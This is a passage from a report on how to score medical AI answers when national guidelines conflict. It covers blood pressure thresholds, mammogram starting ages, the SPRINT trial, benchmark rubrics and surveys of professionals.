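| BMJ Best Practice, International edition | Its sources disagree: yes in American guidelines, no in British and European ones | Yes in American guidelines, no in British and European ones | Yes in British guidelines, no in American and European ones |

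WHO has the best claim to speak for all countries, but a developer would need another source to determine whether the man has high blood pressure. NICE and the American societies each give complete answers, but using either as the standard would apply one country's judgments everywhere.

The editors of a synthesis still have to choose where its sources conflict, even though drawing on several bodies seems fairer. According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, the International edition of BMJ Best Practice uses American, British, European, Australasian and other guidelines, but relies mainly on British and European ones for some topics. Its editors can't average 130/80 and 140/90, since a clinic threshold of 135/85 would match none of the guidelines. If they print both thresholds and say who uses which, a reward based on their text no longer has a single standard.

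The publisher maintains two editions, American and International. Bergamaschi and colleagues worked with 354 topics from the American edition, 82 of which had an International counterpart because recommendations differ between regions. A Gemini model compared the pairs and wrote 731 test scenarios based on differences in thresholds, first-choice drugs, dose limits and reasons for surgery. The numbers offer some support to both views. About three-quarters of the topics had no separate International version in the collection, which suggests that one text may be enough for much of medicine. For the other quarter, the publisher, which specialises in synthesising evidence, decided that one text was not enough.

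The main objection to a single standard is that every candidate reflects some health system's choices. Under NICE's guidelines, a well-insured American could miss out on an effective treatment because of England's health budget. The USPSTF's advice to start mammograms at 40 would be hard to follow in a country with few machines, and WHO's higher blood pressure target might lead to less treatment than a patient in a rich country would get from his own doctor.

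Identical advice doesn't treat people equally if only some can act on it. A 42-year-old American woman with private insurance can usually get the recommended mammogram for free, while an English woman of the same age would probably have to pay.

There is also a risk that nobody will choose the standard deliberately. The models in the imaging study already tended toward American answers, and the Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested scored higher on American scenarios than on International ones. If a developer trains only for consistency, the American default is likely to become the standard.

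Supporters can reply that following each patient's national guideline also means accepting such choices, from every country at once. With one published standard, critics can at least see whose judgments the model applies and argue for changing them. Supporters could also limit the standard to facts such as drug interactions and toxic doses, and leave services and prices to local rules. That compromise is sensible for many questions, but it doesn't settle whether the man at 134/84 has hypertension, because the diagnosis, though it sounds like a biological fact, depends on the threshold a panel chose.

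### A survey of 348 professionals

Bui and colleagues told people in Germany, Spain and the United States that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, and asked them to choose between two opinions. One was that language shouldn't influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The other was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should reflect medical practice in that culture.

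| Profession | People | Preferred the same answer in every language (average of the three countries) | By country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 170 | 53.7% | Germany 65%, Spain 53%, United States 43% |
| Language technology | 121 | 61.2% | No country clearly different from an even split |
| Anthropology | 57 | 19.2% | 25% or less in each country |

Only the anthropologists had a clear preference in all three countries. Among medical respondents, the German majority for consistency and the gap between Germany and the United States were both statistically significant. Bui and colleagues suggest that American doctors may be more aware of cultural differences, and found that American medical papers mention culture more often than Spanish or German ones. But with only three countries, the ranking by mentions of culture would match the ranking by respondents' preferences by chance one time in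 six.

Some groups were small. The Spanish language technology group had only 21 people, and at least 16 of them would have had to agree for the result to count as significant, so the lack of a clear majority there doesn't show that opinion was evenly divided. Not all the "medical professionals" were experienced doctors. Nine of the 60 in Germany gave high school as their highest qualification, and some respondents hadn't yet graduated.

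The survey also doesn't ask people to choose between the local and single-standard views. Someone who thinks the patient's country should determine the answer could agree that the language shouldn't. For example, a British doctor with a Polish-speaking patient in Leeds would want the model to follow NICE in both English and Polish. Someone who wants answers based only on science might reject every guideline as the standard, a position closer to the evidence view. The other option refers to cultural ideas of healing, which could include traditional medicine that no national guideline recommends.

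Respondents noticed some of these problems. Of the 44 who left relevant comments, 13 mainly wanted the same medical content in wording that suited the reader, and 8 objected that language and culture are different things.

The survey also doesn't show which approach is better for patients, because it collected opinions, not health outcomes. It covered only three wealthy countries, so it leaves out the people whom the objection about poorer health systems most concerns.

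Bui and colleagues put the same question to 11 open language models and told them to answer as medical professionals from each country. The models chose consistency 83.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the people surveyed. A developer who asked a model what doctors want would overestimate their support for giving the same answer in every language.

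## Following the evidence, or accepting several guidelines and saying that they differ

Under both the local and single-standard views, a reward should follow one guideline, though the views differ on which. Under the evidence view, it should follow studies and patients' outcomes, whatever any guideline recommends. Under the disclosure view, it should accept any recognised guideline and credit an answer for telling the patient that guidelines differ. An answer to the man at 134/84 would be rewarded under the evidence view for accurately describing what a blood pressure drug would do for him, and under the disclosure view for accurately describing which doctors would prescribe it.

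### The argument for rewarding outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid make a detailed case for the evidence view in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They begin by noting that American doctors usually spend about as long in residency as in medical school, and that during residency they see what happens to the patients they treat. Language models learn medicine mostly from text. Kaul and Khurshid compared medical models released since 2023 and found that the only ones trained on treatments paired with what happened afterwards were small models that learned from sequences of events in health records, not from language.

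Their second premise is that guidelines are a poor substitute for outcomes. People write guidelines for other people, so the decision trees have to stay simple, and panels revise them slowly. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure. She took diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the ankles swell, and furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling. The furosemide worsened her low potassium. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from published sources, produced a plan labelled guideline-directed that increased the furosemide. Her doctor had realised that the diltiazem was creating the need for furosemide, so he stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which treated both the swelling and the heart condition.

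The example is a weaker argument against guidelines than it appears. American heart failure guidelines advise against diltiazem for patients whose hearts pump as weakly as hers, so her doctor could have stopped it while following them. One published success also can't show how often departing from guidelines helps, and doctors are probably less likely to publish cases where doing so went badly.

The third premise is that agreement with human experts can't show whether a model has surpassed them. Kaul and Khurshid return to the 5,105 HealthBench judgments on factual accuracy, where the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Even if the grader and both clinicians were right whenever all three agreed, the grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, depending on who was right in the other cases. A reward for matching guidelines has the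 same weakness. If a guideline is wrong about low-risk patients, a model loses points for giving them correct advice.

Kaul and Khurshid conclude that developers should train medical models more on records that follow patients over time, and test them more on the results of randomised trials. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models in an earlier review, they found only 16 reusable benchmarks that were about treatment and used real outcomes. They hope that AI will eventually help write guidelines.

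Their proposal suggests a related rubric reward, though they don't design one. A developer could describe a completed trial to the model, ask it to predict the difference between the two groups, and reward it for coming close. The developer would have to choose trials whose results the model hadn't read in training.

### How GAPS turns a guideline into criteria

*GAPS*, the benchmark that generates its rubrics automatically, uses graded evidence too, but keeps a guideline at the centre. Its first public set has 92 questions about lung cancer and 1,691 criteria. The process works as follows:

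1. The developers choose one recent guideline as the anchor. For lung cancer they used the guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres.
2. Software collects the papers that the guideline cites, the papers that those cite, and one more layer, then freezes the collection.
3. For each question, a language model defines the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes. It searches the collection for guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies.
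4. If it finds too little, it broadens the search, for example to similar patients. If sources conflict, it records this and gives priority to higher-ranked evidence about patients like the one in the question.
5. It summarises the evidence, notes how certain it is, and extracts criteria from the summary.

The positive criteria are must-have, should-have or nice-to-have. The negative criteria rank errors by how much harm they could do. Scoring works much as it does in HealthBench, except that a single critical error, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, reduces the score to zero.

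Supporters of the evidence view would object to the order of the search. Under GRADE, a recommendation is the product of weighing evidence and isn't itself evidence, but *GAPS* ranks guidelines highest. Its software also follows citations only backwards, so the collection leaves out any trial published after the anchor guideline. It includes a rival guideline only if the anchor, or a paper in the anchor's chain of citations, cites it. If the model that writes the criteria classed a dose recommended by a rival body as an overdose, an answer that followed that body would score zero, even if the rest of it was good.

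Seven of the 92 questions deal with incomplete or conflicting evidence, which the benchmark defines to include guidelines that disagree. A model should acknowledge the gap and justify its advice on these questions. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, averaged 0.45 on them, compared with 0.68 on questions about treatment decisions that the evidence settles. Seven questions are too few for a precise estimate, though the other four models also scored lowest in this category.

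### Objections to the evidence view

Patient records show what happened to people who took a drug, but doctors don't choose those people at random. A man at 134/84 who takes a blood pressure drug usually has another reason to, such as diabetes, which may make him do worse than untreated men. The records also probably contain few treated men of the kind the guidelines now differ on, because before 2025 neither the American nor the English guideline recommended a drug for low-risk men at this blood pressure.

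A randomised trial would avoid the first problem, but it would have to be very large. If 4% of men like him would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and the drug prevents a fifth of these, it would help 8 men in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual level of significance, researchers would need to follow about 17,000 men for ten years.

Kaul and Khurshid accept much of this, including that most databases of patient records aren't ready for large-scale training, and that trials often enrol unusual patients and measure only average effects. They reply that a model can learn how a trial's design biases its result and correct for this, and they recommend a gradual shift over years. But even an exact figure of 8 in 1,000 wouldn't determine whether this man should take a tablet every day, because evidence alone may not settle the threshold for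 treatment, as the next section discusses.

The objection from authority seems harder to answer. Guideline panels usually publish their methods and declare their members' financial interests, so critics know what to challenge. A rubric author who overrules every guideline needs to give others a comparable reason to trust her reading of the trials. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* treats guidelines as the minimum that a medical model must meet before deployment. Kaul and Khurshid anticipate this position and reply that AI should help resolve controversies in medicine instead of passing them on. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but a developer still needs to know who should decide which answer earns the points now.

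The evidence view works better for criteria about facts than for criteria about recommendations. A rubric could give points for "says that the benefit of a drug for someone at his level of risk is probably small, and uncertain". American and English doctors could both accept this criterion, since even the American panel acknowledged that data on low-risk patients are limited.

### The case for disclosure

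Supporters of the disclosure view hold that when recognised bodies give conflicting advice, no single recommendation should earn all the points. Their main argument comes from shared decision-making, in which a doctor and patient choose together after discussing the options, the likely benefits and harms, and what the patient cares about. A patient who hears only one recommendation may not realise there is a choice.

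Some research suggests that information helps patients judge a recommendation for themselves. *Can facts trump unconditional trust?* reports an experiment in which participants read about a cancer screening test, chose whether to have it, and then imagined that their own doctor recommended for or against it. The doctor mentioned only benefits or only harms and gave no numbers, much as German gynaecologists had been found to do when discussing mammograms. Participants who had first read evidence-based information were about half as likely as the others to be swayed by the doctor. This supports telling patients what a test achieves, not only that experts disagree about it.

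Developers of medical assistants already have to decide what to do about conflicting sources. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from a collection of medical documents. A review of its errors found 16 cases in which two retrieved passages conflicted. One source advised repeating a dose of emergency contraception if the patient vomited within three hours, while WHO's limit was two. Two WHO documents disagreed about whether active labour starts at a cervical dilation of 4 cm or 5 cm. The developers list three options: preferring the local or newest protocol, showing both, or flagging the conflict to the clinician. They leave the choice open until they can consult clinicians.

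*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026), which answers questions about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), shows both sides when sources conflict. NICE advises against graded exercise therapy for the condition and doesn't accept cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as a primary treatment. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, reports a short-term benefit from CBT, partly because it judged the same trial differently from NICE. Chen wrote a register of four such conflicts. When a question touches one of them and the retrieved passages disagree, the system instructs the model to present both positions and attribute each to its source. For other questions, it ranks passages about the conflict lower so that they are less likely to appear.

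On Chen's roughly 150 questions about conflicts, the full system scored 92.5%. A simpler version, which retrieved passages without a plan for conflicts, scored 86.2%, no better than the underlying model with no retrieval (87.6%). However, Chen built both the system and the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% without the register or the retrieved passages.

### Sample criteria for two patients

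The rubric below is invented. It covers two patients, neither of whom mentions a country. A man asks whether he has high blood pressure, and a 42-year-old woman at average risk of breast cancer asks whether to book a mammogram.

| | Man at 134/84 | Woman of 42 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the disagreement | Says that guidelines differ on whether this is hypertension | Says that countries start routine mammograms at different ages | +1 |
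| Attributes the American position | Stage 1 hypertension under the AHA/ACC guideline | Every two years from 40, according to the USPSTF | +3 |
| Attributes another position | Below the 140/90 threshold of NICE and the ESC | First invitation from the UK programme at 50 to 53 | +3 |
| Asks or infers the country | Asks where he is treated, or states which country it has inferred from a clue such as "my GP" | The same | +3 |
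| Says what would decide the matter | His cardiovascular risk, and whether the reading stays up after several months of lifestyle change | Her family history, and how she weighs a small chance of benefit against false alarms and unnecessary treatment | +3 |
| Gives advice that holds everywhere | Lifestyle changes and another measurement | See a doctor soon about any lump, without waiting for screening | +3 |
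| Gives one position without saying whose it is | "You have hypertension" | "You should start now" | −3 |
| Mentions a disagreement but gives no position | "Guidelines vary, so ask your doctor" | The same | −4 |
| Attributes a position to the wrong body | NICE's threshold is 130/80 | The UK programme advises against mammograms at 42 | −4 |

An answer can earn up to 16 points. One that tells the man only that he has stage 1 hypertension and should change his lifestyle and measure again gets 3 − 3 = 0. Replacing the diagnosis with "guidelines vary, so ask your doctor" gives 1 + 3 − 4, also 0, so a model gains nothing by being vague. Attributing the diagnosis to the American guideline raises the score to 6/16, or 0.38. An answer that attributes only the English position scores the same, so the more common guideline no longer has the advantage it had in the earlier worked example.

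The last row penalises the claim about the UK programme because a starting age isn't advice against earlier screening. In the third row, the author could also accept the European Commission's suggestion not to screen women of her age.

### How people respond to conflicting advice

The main evidence against disclosing that guidelines differ comes from experiments on health news. In *Effects of Media Exposure to Conflicting Information About Mammography* (2018), Nagler, Yzer and Rothman randomly assigned 1,474 American women aged 35 to 55 to read a news story with no, low, medium or high conflict about mammograms. More conflict left the women more confused, more ambivalent about screening and more hostile to cancer recommendations and research.

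Conflicting health information can also make people less receptive to advice that nobody disputes. The University of Minnesota's *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people’s receptivity to messages* (2021) summarises an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Those who had seen conflicting stories about topics such as mammograms and carbohydrates were later more resistant to advertisements for exercise, fruit and vegetables, and bowel cancer screening.

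A larger, more recent trial was more reassuring. *The effect of conflicting versus consistent messaging on older women's support* (Schoenborn, Gollust and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about stopping breast screening in old age on 3,809 American women aged 65 and over. On a seven-point scale, support for stopping averaged 2.68 among women who saw no message, 4.17 among those who saw only messages in favour of stopping, and 3.87 among those who first saw a message recommending continued screening. The conflict thus removed about a fifth of the effect, and few women reported confusion or distrust.

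How an answer describes a conflict may also matter. In *Understanding responses to different types of conflicting information about cancer prevention* (2022), 1,027 American adults read about red meat and cancer. Every type of conflict made them think that scientists agreed less. But people were less fatalistic about cancer when two expert sources disagreed than when both sources described the evidence as mixed. This is a modest reason to give the man at 134/84 the names of the bodies and their thresholds instead of telling him that the science is unclear.

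Naming the sources might also protect trust. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, showed people two sources that gave the same vague estimate, then two that contradicted each other. In one group of 120, the average credibility rating fell from 54 to 39 out of 100, then returned to 55 when participants learned that both sources were doctors. Participants who learned this at the same time as they saw the conflicting estimates still trusted them slightly less than the vague ones. The scenarios were imaginary, and readers may not react to "NICE" as they would to "a doctor".

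None of these studies tested an answer like the one the sample rubric rewards, which explains who recommends what and how to choose. Most of them also compared conflicting advice with consistent advice, which a developer can't honestly offer when guidelines contradict each other. *Conflicting health information*, a review of the research, reports that about 50% to 75% of patients already perceive conflict over cancer screening guidelines. A more useful experiment would give some patients a one-sided answer and others an answer that discloses the disagreement, then show both groups the opposing guideline and measure whom they still trust.

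Disclosure may also change less than its supporters hope. In the focus groups reported in *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women*, many women still thought mammograms should start at 40 after a facilitator told them that experts disagreed.

### Hedging, length and false balance

Critics of disclosure worry that it will teach models to hedge, which they already do often. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found that 85% advised consulting a professional, including 95% of those written for patients and caregivers. Such advice can be sensible, but it doesn't disclose that guidelines differ. A criterion that gave disclosure points for it would reward something most answers already contain. The sample rubric avoids this by giving most of its points for specific thresholds, ages and reasons.

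A second worry is that disclosure could lengthen answers, which training on rubrics already tends to make long. But a model can disclose a disagreement in 25 words: "Doctors in the United States call 134/84 stage 1 hypertension, but in England and under European guidance the threshold is 140/90. Where do you live?" Rubric writers can also limit disclosure criteria to questions that the disagreement affects, much as Chen withholds conflicting passages from other questions. Rubrics can also make the opposite mistake of discouraging disclosure. *GAPS* applies a small penalty to text that matches none of its positive criteria, so a useful sentence about a rival guideline could lose points unless the rubric includes a criterion for it.

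False balance is a more serious problem, because giving two positions equal space can make a weak one look respectable. A disclosure criterion therefore has to specify which sources count. A workable minimum is a current guideline from a public body or professional society that publishes its methods. This would exclude wellness blogs and NICE's previous guideline on ME/CFS, which the current one reversed. The answer should also report how strong each body's recommendation is. The American target of below 130/80 is only class 2b for a low-risk man, so an answer that presents it as firm advice overstates the disagreement with NICE.

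Even that minimum leaves room for bias. If a developer lists only American and British bodies, the answers will disclose only disagreements between those bodies, and a patient in Brazil may not learn what the country's health ministry recommends.

### Emergencies

In an emergency, the user needs one instruction. French and American hospitals may scan stroke patients differently, but a woman whose husband's face has just drooped only needs to know to call an ambulance. A rubric for her question should give no points for explaining the difference and should deduct points if an explanation comes before the instruction.

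Clinicians can be in the same position. A midwife who asks *MAM-AI* whether a woman is in active labour can't settle at the bedside whether it begins at 4 cm or 5 cm. She needs her unit's protocol, and the people who maintain it can look into the conflict later. The case is less clear-cut when a woman vomits two and a half hours after taking emergency contraception. The two sources give different advice, and the midwife has time to read a sentence about both but not to wait days for an answer.

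### When to accept either answer and when to demand disclosure

A rubric author can choose between these approaches by asking whether the disagreement changes what this user should do, and whether there is time to discuss it.

| Situation | What the criterion should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One answer follows both guidelines | Require that answer | A calcium-channel blocker as the first and only drug for a 60-year-old without diabetes |
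| The guidelines conflict, but not on what the user asked or should do next | Accept either position, with no points for disclosure | The man at 134/84 asks how to eat less salt, and the answer calls his reading "high" or "slightly raised" |
| The guidelines conflict on the user's decision, and the country is unknown | Demand disclosure | The man asks whether he has hypertension, or the woman of 42 asks whether to book a mammogram |
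| The user needs to act immediately | Require one instruction first | A suspected stroke |

When the country is known, the disclosure view comes close to the local view, but the two can still lead to different scores. Suppose the woman of 42 lives in Manchester and asks whether she should have a mammogram. An answer that tells her the NHS will invite her from 50 could earn full marks under a strict local rubric. A disclosure rubric would also require it to mention that an American panel recommends starting at 40, because she might want to consider paying for a private mammogram. If she asks only when her first NHS invitation will arrive, "between your 50th and 53rd birthdays" is a complete answer under either rubric.

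## Whether the bodies disagree about evidence or about values and resources

The four views differ partly because they rest on different explanations of why guidelines conflict. If one panel has misread the trials, its patients are getting wrong advice, and better evidence should decide which answer earns the points, which would favour the evidence view. If the panels agree on the facts but weigh them differently, both can be right for their own populations. That favours the local view, or the disclosure view when nobody knows where the patient lives.

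### How the same evidence produces different thresholds

Suppose several panels agree that a blood pressure drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks and strokes, whatever the patient's starting risk. The number needed to treat (NNT) is the number of people who have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one event:

$$\text{NNT} = \frac{1}{\text{risk without the drug} \times \text{relative risk reduction}}$$

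The panels differ only in the highest NNT they will accept.

| Ten-year risk without the drug | Events prevented per 1,000 people | NNT | Accepts up to 50 | Accepts up to 70 | Accepts up to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 125 | No drug | No drug | Drug |
| 7.5% | 15 | 67 | No drug | Drug | Drug |
| 10% | 20 | 50 | Drug | Drug | Drug |
| 20% | 40 | 25 | Drug | Drug | Drug |

The strictest panel recommends treatment from a risk of 10%, the middle one from about 7% and the most generous from about 4%. A panel might accept a high number needed to treat (NNT) because the tablets are cheap, because doctors have time to monitor patients, or because it thinks people fear a stroke far more than a daily pill.

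A factual disagreement can have the same effect. If a fourth panel believes the drug prevents only a tenth of events but accepts an NNT of 100, it will also treat people whose risk is 10% or higher. Its threshold is then the same as the strictest panel's, although the two disagree about both the drug's effect and the acceptable NNT. A rubric author therefore can't tell from the thresholds alone why two guidelines differ, and has to read the panels' reasons.

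### Sorting disagreements by cause

To find out why two recommendations differ, *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*, which covers COVID-19 scans, proposes first checking whether they concern the same patients, intervention, comparison and outcomes. If they match fully, any remaining difference must come from how the panels moved from evidence to a decision, including their judgments about certainty, patients' preferences, cost and feasibility.

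Some of the conflicts described earlier, such as the one over mammograms at 42, don't get past the first step, because one body advises doctors and the other advises ministers on a national programme.

Panels may also read different studies. A 2002 comparison of diabetes guidelines from 13 countries found that only 18% of the cited studies appeared in more than one guideline. The recommendations were still broadly similar, so citing different studies doesn't necessarily lead to different advice.

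A panel's method can also affect its advice. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* examined strong recommendations that rested on weak evidence, which GRADE permits in five situations. In the ACC/AHA guidelines, 206 of 232 such recommendations fitted none of the five. The odds of an unjustified strong recommendation were 2.6 times higher when the panel worked by consensus. Two panels with the same evidence and the same values could therefore disagree about how firmly to recommend a drug.

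Neither study measured how often contradictions between national guidelines come from disagreements about evidence rather than values. Bui and colleagues conclude from their osteoporosis example that guidelines depend on economic conditions and subjective preferences as well as science, but one example isn't enough to determine how much each contributes.

### SPRINT and the blood pressure target

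Much of the disagreement over blood pressure targets goes back to SPRINT, an American trial of 9,361 people. Wright, Williamson and colleagues (2015) enrolled people aged 50 or over who had a systolic pressure of 130 to 180 and raised cardiovascular risk, but no diabetes or previous stroke. They randomly assigned half to a target below 120 and half to a target below 140. After a year, the groups' systolic pressures averaged 121.4 and 136.2.

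The trial stopped early, after a median of 3.26 years, because patients assigned to the lower target were clearly doing better. They had heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and similar events at a rate of 1.65% a year, compared with 2.19% in the other group, and 155 of them died, compared with 210 in the other group. Doctors had to treat 61 people to the lower target over that period to prevent one event.

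The lower target also caused harm. *Managing Hypertension in Older Adults* adds up SPRINT's reports of low blood pressure, fainting, kidney injury and related problems, which affected 15.1% of the lower-target group and 11.1% of the higher-target group. For every 1,000 people, the lower target prevented about 16 cardiovascular events and gave about 40 more people one of these problems. Later trials suggest the harms may be rarer elsewhere. In *Systolic blood pressure targets below 120 mm Hg*, a meta-analysis of 39,433 patients, fainting affected 0.8% with intensive treatment and 0.5% without.

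How to weigh 16 against 40 depends on values. A stroke is usually much worse than a faint, so the low American and European targets are easy to defend, but a frail woman who lives alone and fears falling could reasonably prefer a higher one.

NICE's committee also questioned the evidence, mainly because of how SPRINT measured blood pressure. The trial's staff used an automatic device that waited five minutes before taking three readings, and they could leave the room. NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019), a consultation draft, cites evidence that this method could give readings as much as 13 mmHg lower than those from an ordinary British clinic. Adding 13 to the two groups' averages gives about 134 and 149 mmHg. With that adjustment, the group that did better in SPRINT had only reached the target NICE already recommended. If the two methods give the same readings, SPRINT supports a target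 close to 120 mmHg.

According to *Blood pressure measurement*, Canada's hypertension society prefers automated readings, while the European and international societies advise against taking them with nobody else in the room. Researchers can test whether being alone changes a patient's reading by measuring the same patients both ways, but they don't yet agree on the result. *Comparison of unattended, attended and routine clinic systolic blood pressure measurements* describes the earlier comparisons as mixed.

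Guideline bodies can respond to the measurement problem with different targets. The American panel of 2017 set its target at 130 instead of 120, partly to allow for the gap between trial and clinic readings. *Current applications and limitations of European guidelines on blood pressure measurement* recounts that European researchers raised the same objection as NICE. The ESC still adopted a target of 120 to 129 in 2024 and told doctors to get as close to it as the patient can tolerate.

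NICE's committee had other objections to the trial. More than 90% of the participants already took blood pressure drugs, and a third started with a systolic pressure below 132. The protocol required doctors to reduce the dose for anyone in the higher-target group whose pressure fell below 130, which British doctors wouldn't normally do. SPRINT therefore partly compared increasing treatment with reducing it.

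The committee's reading of the harms looks weaker. NICE counted injuries from falls as a harm, using data on the 6,715 trial participants not known to have kidney disease. In the whole trial, 7.1% of each group had a fall that sent them to hospital or an emergency department. *Efficacy and safety of intensive vs. standard blood pressure control*, a 2026 meta-analysis, also found no significant increase in falls, although fainting rose by half.

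Timing also explains some of the gap. NICE's committee decided in 2019, before two large Chinese trials, ESPRIT and BPROAD, tested the same pair of targets. The 2026 meta-analysis found 14% fewer deaths with intensive treatment, but the result is no longer statistically significant if either SPRINT or ESPRIT is left out. SPRINT's results held up in its *Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control (2021)*, with event rates of 1.77% a year under intensive treatment and 2.40% under standard treatment, though the difference in heart failure disappeared once researchers included the months after the trial. On balance, the case for a lower target is stronger than when NICE rejected it.

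More evidence could therefore remove much of the disagreement over targets for people at high risk. It could do less to resolve the disagreement over the 45-year-old at 134/84, who was too young and too healthy to join SPRINT. The trial provides little evidence about harm even for its participants with a ten-year risk below 7.5%. In *The Effects of Intensive Blood Pressure Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the estimated effect on low blood pressure in that group ranges from a 42% reduction to a fourteenfold increase. A very large trial could accurately estimate the NNT for people like him, but it couldn't settle whether that NNT was low enough to justify treatment or whether to call his reading hypertension.

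### How cost enters a threshold

When NICE's hypertension committee met, NICE generally considered a treatment good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. In December 2025 ministers agreed to raise this range to £25,000 to £35,000 for new medicines.

Suppose that treating 1,000 people for ten years costs £1 million, that the drug prevents a fifth of events, and that each event prevented adds 2.5 QALYs. At a risk of 10%, the drug prevents 20 events and adds 50 QALYs, at £20,000 each. At a risk of 5%, it adds only 25, at £40,000 each. NICE would accept the first and probably reject the second, while a country willing to pay £50,000 would accept both. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the savings from avoided hospital care.)

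NICE's *Rationale and impact* reports that, in the real model, drugs for 60-year-olds with a clinic reading of 140/90 or more were cost-effective at a ten-year risk of 10%, with some uncertainty at around 5%. For 40- and 50-year-olds with the same reading, they were cost-effective even at 5%. The committee still recommended only that doctors "consider" drugs for people under 60 with a risk below 10%, mainly because it was unsure how much these patients would benefit, rather than because of cost.

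Officially, cost does not explain England's higher blood pressure target either. NICE's committee found no usable economic study of lower targets, and based its decision on their harms and on the weaknesses of the SPRINT trial. Developers therefore can't assume that every difference between NICE and an American body comes from the NHS budget.

The law that set up the USPSTF lists cost-effectiveness among the evidence to review, but the panel leaves cost out of its grades. This only partly separates the medical question from the question of what insurers and taxpayers should pay for, since A and B grades trigger insurance cover. American screening advice may therefore be more generous than British advice even where both panels read the evidence the same way.

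### Mammograms in the forties

The main trial of breast screening in this age group was the UK Age trial, which randomised 160,921 women between 1991 and 1997 (Moss, Thomas and colleagues, 2005, *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40*). The trial invited a third of them to yearly mammograms from the age of 40 or 41, and the others waited for the national programme's first invitation at 50 to 52. Between 68% and 70% of those invited attended most rounds.

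In the final results, published in 2020, 83 of about 54,000 invited women had died within ten years from a breast cancer found during the trial's screening period, compared with 219 of about 107,000 in the other group. This is a relative reduction of 25%. The absolute reduction was about 0.5 deaths per 1,000 women invited, from 2.0 to 1.5, or roughly one death per 1,000 women who actually had the mammograms. The relative benefit didn't continue after the first ten years.

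The computer models for the USPSTF's 2024 recommendation estimate that starting screening at 40 instead of 50, with a mammogram every two years, would avert one to two more deaths per 1,000 women over their lifetimes. The earlier start would also produce about 500 more false alarms and about two more cases of overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused trouble if undetected. The trial and the models broadly agree on the size of the benefit, although they tested different schedules and cancer treatment has improved since the 1990s.

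Overdiagnosis is harder to measure because only long follow-up can show how many of the extra cancers found in women invited to screening would eventually have appeared anyway. In an interim analysis of the British trial, Moss, Waller and colleagues (2005) found 8% more invasive cancers among the invited women and attributed the excess to earlier diagnosis. By the end of the trial, its researchers estimated that overdiagnosis was small at most.

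False alarms depend partly on how a country reads its mammograms. The 500 American false alarms come from giving 1,000 women five extra mammograms each in their forties, which is about 100 false alarms per 1,000 scans. In the British trial, 46 of every 1,000 first scans led to further tests, and some of those women did have cancer. The comparison is rough, because the British trial used film and the American models assume newer equipment. But British women would probably have fewer false alarms than American women, so greater expected harm from false alarms doesn't explain why Britain starts screening later.

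The guidelines differ mostly because the panels had to decide different things. The USPSTF gave weight to the rising number of breast cancers among American women in their forties and to the higher death rate among Black women. Unlike the USPSTF, the UK National Screening Committee has to consider what else the money could buy, and every extra round of invitations needs radiologists whom the NHS could use elsewhere.

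Countries can draw different policies from the same trial. *Breast cancer screening*, a joint statement by three Brazilian medical societies, cites the British trial's 25% reduction to support its recommendation that Brazil screen women from 40, although Britain does not screen from that age. The societies add that women in this age group make up a larger share of breast cancer patients in developing countries, which is a reason for different advice even where the relative benefit is the same.

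Narod (2021), in *Countercurrents*, discusses whether the British trial could settle whether screening should start at 40 or 50. Earlier trials had left the question open, and critics blamed the lack of benefit in a Canadian one on faulty randomisation and old equipment. The British trial seems to have settled roughly how many deaths screening prevents. Better data on overdiagnosis would help, but most of the remaining disagreement would persist, because no trial can determine whether preventing one death is worth several hundred false alarms. AgeX, a larger English trial, tests an extra invitation at 47 to 49, so it won't settle the question for a woman of 42 either.

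### Sore throats and rheumatic fever

Panels also agree on most of the facts about sore throats. In pooled trials, antibiotics shorten the illness by about 16 hours on average. They cut the risk of rheumatic fever by roughly two-thirds, although that figure comes mainly from trials on American military bases in the 1950s.

How much antibiotics help by preventing rheumatic fever depends on how common the disease is. On the military bases where this was studied, about 3% of untreated patients with a strep infection developed it, so doctors had to treat 50 people to prevent one case. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, a plausible figure for a rich country today, they would have to treat 15,000. If one course in 20 caused diarrhoea or a rash, preventing one case would cause 750 such reactions and add to antibiotic resistance. This is why WHO's AWaRe book can recommend different treatment in different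 places without contradicting itself.

Rheumatic fever is rare in both the United States and England, so baseline risk doesn't explain why their guidelines on strep throat differ. The American panel considers a confirmed infection worth treating, to prevent complications and stop it spreading, and relies on the throat swab to avoid unnecessary prescriptions. NICE sees little point in looking for an infection that usually clears up by itself, and gives more weight to antibiotic resistance, which harms future patients rather than the one being treated.

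A trial big enough to measure an effect on rheumatic fever in either country would be impractical. Better estimates of how much resistance each course of penicillin causes would be more useful, but they would not determine how much discomfort a patient should accept for other people's benefit.

### Endocarditis after the 2008 change

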